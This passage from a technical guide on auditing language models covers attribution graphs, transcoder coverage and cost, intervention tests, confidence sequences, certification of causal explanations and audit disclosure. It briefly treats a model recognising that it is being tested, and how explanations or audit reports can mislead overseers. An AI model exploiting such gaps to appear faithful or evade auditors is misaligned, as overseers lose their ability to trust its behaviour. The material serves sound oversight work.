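The word "National" has very little influence in the real graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain. This gap could be serious in an audit. If a model recognises a test because one head attends to a telltale phrase, the graph can show that information came from the phrase but not why the head attended to it.

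### How much of the computation the graphs cover

Ameisen and colleagues report several figures that are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 50% | How often the model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward blocks has the same most likely next token as the original |
| 100% | How closely the version for a single prompt matches the original's output, with error nodes and fixed attention |
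| 20% | How much less of the behaviour the graph explains after pruning removes about nine-tenths of its nodes |

The 50% figure comes from their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model. They tested it on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. The figure measures agreement on outputs, so it doesn't mean the transcoder accounts for half of the computation. The perfect match isn't evidence of understanding either, because the error nodes correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong.

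Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People then choose which paths to follow and which features to group, and two auditors could choose differently.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by explaining attention patterns through pairs of features and adding the results to the graphs. Pairs are a natural unit because an attention score is the product of a query and a key, and each is roughly a sum of feature contributions. With about 100 active features at each of two tokens, one score has about 10,000 possible pairs, so these graphs need heavy pruning too.

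Auditors can also use the method on open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a software library for finding and testing feature circuits, which its developers tried on models with up to 14 billion weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. No one seems to have published a percentage for the later methods that is comparable to the 2025 figures, so auditors should measure the unexplained share on their own prompts.

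The transcoder also takes a lot of computation to train. For the example model, a transcoder with 10,000 features per layer would have 320,000 in total, close to the smallest size that Ameisen and colleagues used. Features in the first layer write to 32 layers, those in the second to 31, and so on, which makes 528 sets of output weights. Each set has 10,000 × 4,096 weights, so the total is 21.6 billion, more than twice as many as the model itself has. Separate transcoders for each layer would need only 1.3 billion output weights, but they produce more complicated circuits.

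### Testing an explanation by changing the model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and it needs a test there. In the invented example, the graph predicts that switching off the "Digital" feature will lower the "say DAG" feature from 5.0 to 3.2. The auditor can test this as follows:

1. He writes down the predicted change and how far off it may be, before running anything.
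2. He makes the change in the original model, with attention free to respond. In the fixed version, the prediction would come true automatically.
3. He measures the target feature and the output.
4. He repeats the test with a change of the same size in a random direction, because any large change can disrupt a model.
5. He tries prompts that he didn't use to build the explanation.

A result of 3.3 would support the graph, while 4.8 would mean the feature matters much less than predicted, perhaps because another part of the model compensates. The auditor should also test predictions of no effect, such as the claim that a pruned feature is unimportant.

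Ameisen and colleagues ran tests of this kind and found that the results generally matched their graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. Users of the open library *circuit-tracer* can set features to any value and observe how the output changes, according to its PyPI page.

### How many tests an auditor needs

A single patch on one pair of prompts is weak evidence, so researchers average over many. Asiaee observes that they usually report the average alone, although it depends on which tests they happened to run. Under *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the auditor first states exactly which average he is estimating:

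θ = the average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here X is an input, I is an intervention, and Y is a score between 0 and 1, such as recovery. D is the stated range of inputs and Π is the stated range of interventions.

The choice of Π can determine the test's result. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a classifier of handwritten digits by keeping the 256 of its 512 hidden units whose activations varied most. Asiaee then swapped internal values between images in both the original and simplified networks and checked whether their predictions still agreed. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed 99.0% of the time. At 50%, they agreed 68.9% of the time. An auditor who reported the 99.0% figure without the swap rate would make the simplified network look much more faithful than it is.

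Stopping early is another problem. An auditor who checks his results every hour and stops when they look good will tend to overstate them. For a number of tests n fixed in advance, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 0.030. A *confidence sequence* stays valid however often the auditor looks, but the simplest kind widens the margin to 0.070.

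Asiaee gets much narrower margins with a method based on betting. For each possible value of the average, the auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against that value on every new score. If the value is correct, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can rule out any value whose stake reaches 20. The method works especially well when the scores vary little. In the GPT-2 Small experiment, the margin after 2,000 tests was about 0.005.

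A circuit of 13 of the model's 144 attention heads had an average recovery of 0.972 on the "Mary" task. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that recovery was at least 0.90, while the simple method needed 1,875. But a circuit with only three of these heads scored 0.964 and passed after 110 tests. The other ten heads added less than one percentage point, so high recovery doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

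These scores also hide cases where a patch moves the score in the wrong direction, because Asiaee limits every recovery to between 0% and 100%. If one patch recovers 100% and another moves the score just as far the wrong way, the true average is 0%, but the reported average is 50%. An auditor should report how often the limit changed a value.

An auditor can concentrate on interventions that look likely to fail, provided he weights the results. If an intervention makes up 1% of Π and he runs it 10% of the time, each of its results gets a weight of one tenth. Asiaee found that this kind of targeting usually slowed the confirmation of good explanations. It also wasn't clearly better than random sampling at exposing a bad explanation. Targeting took a median of 118 tests, and random sampling took 88.

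An auditor who searches many components needs a stricter standard for each one. Testing all 1,024 heads in the example model with a 5% risk of error for each could produce about 51 false findings. Dividing the 5% by 1,024 keeps the risk of even one false finding to at most 5%.

All of this makes the estimate of a chosen score more reliable, but Asiaee acknowledges that it can't show whether the explanation describes the model's real causal structure.

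### When every candidate explanation is wrong

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that fit all the observations but predict different results for interventions. The networks are given three handwritten digits in red or green ink. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the second digit, and otherwise it selects the third. The network has to decide whether the selected digit is 5 or more.

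In the images the auditor observes, digits of 5 or more are always red and smaller ones are always green. On these images, a network that has learned colours therefore behaves exactly like one that has learned shapes. Each of the three digits could be read by its shape, by its colour, by requiring both or by accepting either, so 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 explanations fit. Networks trained on such images scored 100% on new ones of the same kind, but the intended explanation, based on shape, made wrong predictions for 52% of interventions that changed one or two things at once.

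To choose among the 64, Khanzadeh and colleagues run the least demanding intervention on which the remaining explanations disagree, then discard those that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until no permitted intervention up to a set size can distinguish the explanations that are left. They then issue a certificate that these explanations correctly predict the network's response to every such intervention. When they changed only the images and made at most two changes at once, six interventions were always enough, and six yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. The certificate was correct in all 53,496 runs where the true explanation was among the candidates.

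The method failed on ten networks with a bypass. These networks have an internal unit that reports the pointer's size, and it is right for 99.0% of digits in the unexpected colour. A probe on this unit would suggest that the network reads shapes. But the output ignores the unit and gets the pointer's colour through a separate route, so none of the 64 explanations is true. When the permitted interventions included changes to internal units, the results were:

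| Most changes at once | Wrong certificates | Wrong certificates exposed by 20 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 93% |
| 3 | 100% | 96% |

About half of the certificates survived at the smallest size because the wrong explanation can still predict the right output. When the second and third digits are both large or both small, it makes no difference which one the pointer selects. In a second version of the study, with a continuous range of colours, 37% of these certificates were wrong at the smallest size tested and 97% at the larger one.

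All 64 explanations assume that the pointer's unit matters, so the method never tests that assumption. In one run, it flipped the unit to try to make the network select another digit. The output didn't change, and the method treated this as information about the other digit. The certificates for the same networks were correct when only the images were changed. The explanations described the networks' behaviour accurately but were wrong about their internal workings.

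An auditor should therefore also test some interventions chosen at random, without regard to the explanation. As with sampling customer requests, about 60 random tests give a 95% chance of catching an explanation that fails on 5% of the permitted interventions, and about 300 give the same chance if it fails on 1%.

These networks are much easier to audit than a language model, since they have one unit for each digit. In a language model, the auditor would first have to find the directions that carry the information, and couldn't list every possible explanation.

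### What the audit report should disclose

Another auditor can check an explanation only if the report contains enough detail to repeat the tests. Suppose the auditor claims that the example model's residual stream after layer 12 carries information that makes it answer "Yes" to "Is this a test?". With invented results, the disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the weights, number formats, engine version, and the result of the comparison with the deployed copy |
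| Points recorded | Residual stream after layer 12, at the last token, after the feed-forward addition |
| Inputs | 1,000 pairs of prompts, how the auditor chose them, and which other prompts he used to form the explanation |
| Interventions | Replacing the whole vector with the one from the paired prompt, plus 60 random interventions |
| Result | Average recovery of 0.71, with a 95% confidence sequence from 0.61 to 0.81 |
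| Search | All 32 layers tested, with the interval widened to allow for this |
| Unexplained share | 29% of the difference in scores not recovered |
| Failed predictions | Every failure, with its prompt, the predicted change and the measured change |

For an attribution graph, the unexplained share should include the contribution of the error nodes and what pruning removed. If attention was held fixed, the auditor should report that too. The auditor also needs to supply the transcoder or sparse autoencoder used, because training a new one may produce different features.

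Failed predictions are the easiest results to leave out, since an auditor can adjust his explanation after each failure and report only the last version. To prevent this, he can give the developer or a regulator a hash of his written predictions before each round of tests and publish the predictions afterwards. If the prompts must stay secret for future audits, a second auditor can receive them in confidence and rerun a random selection.
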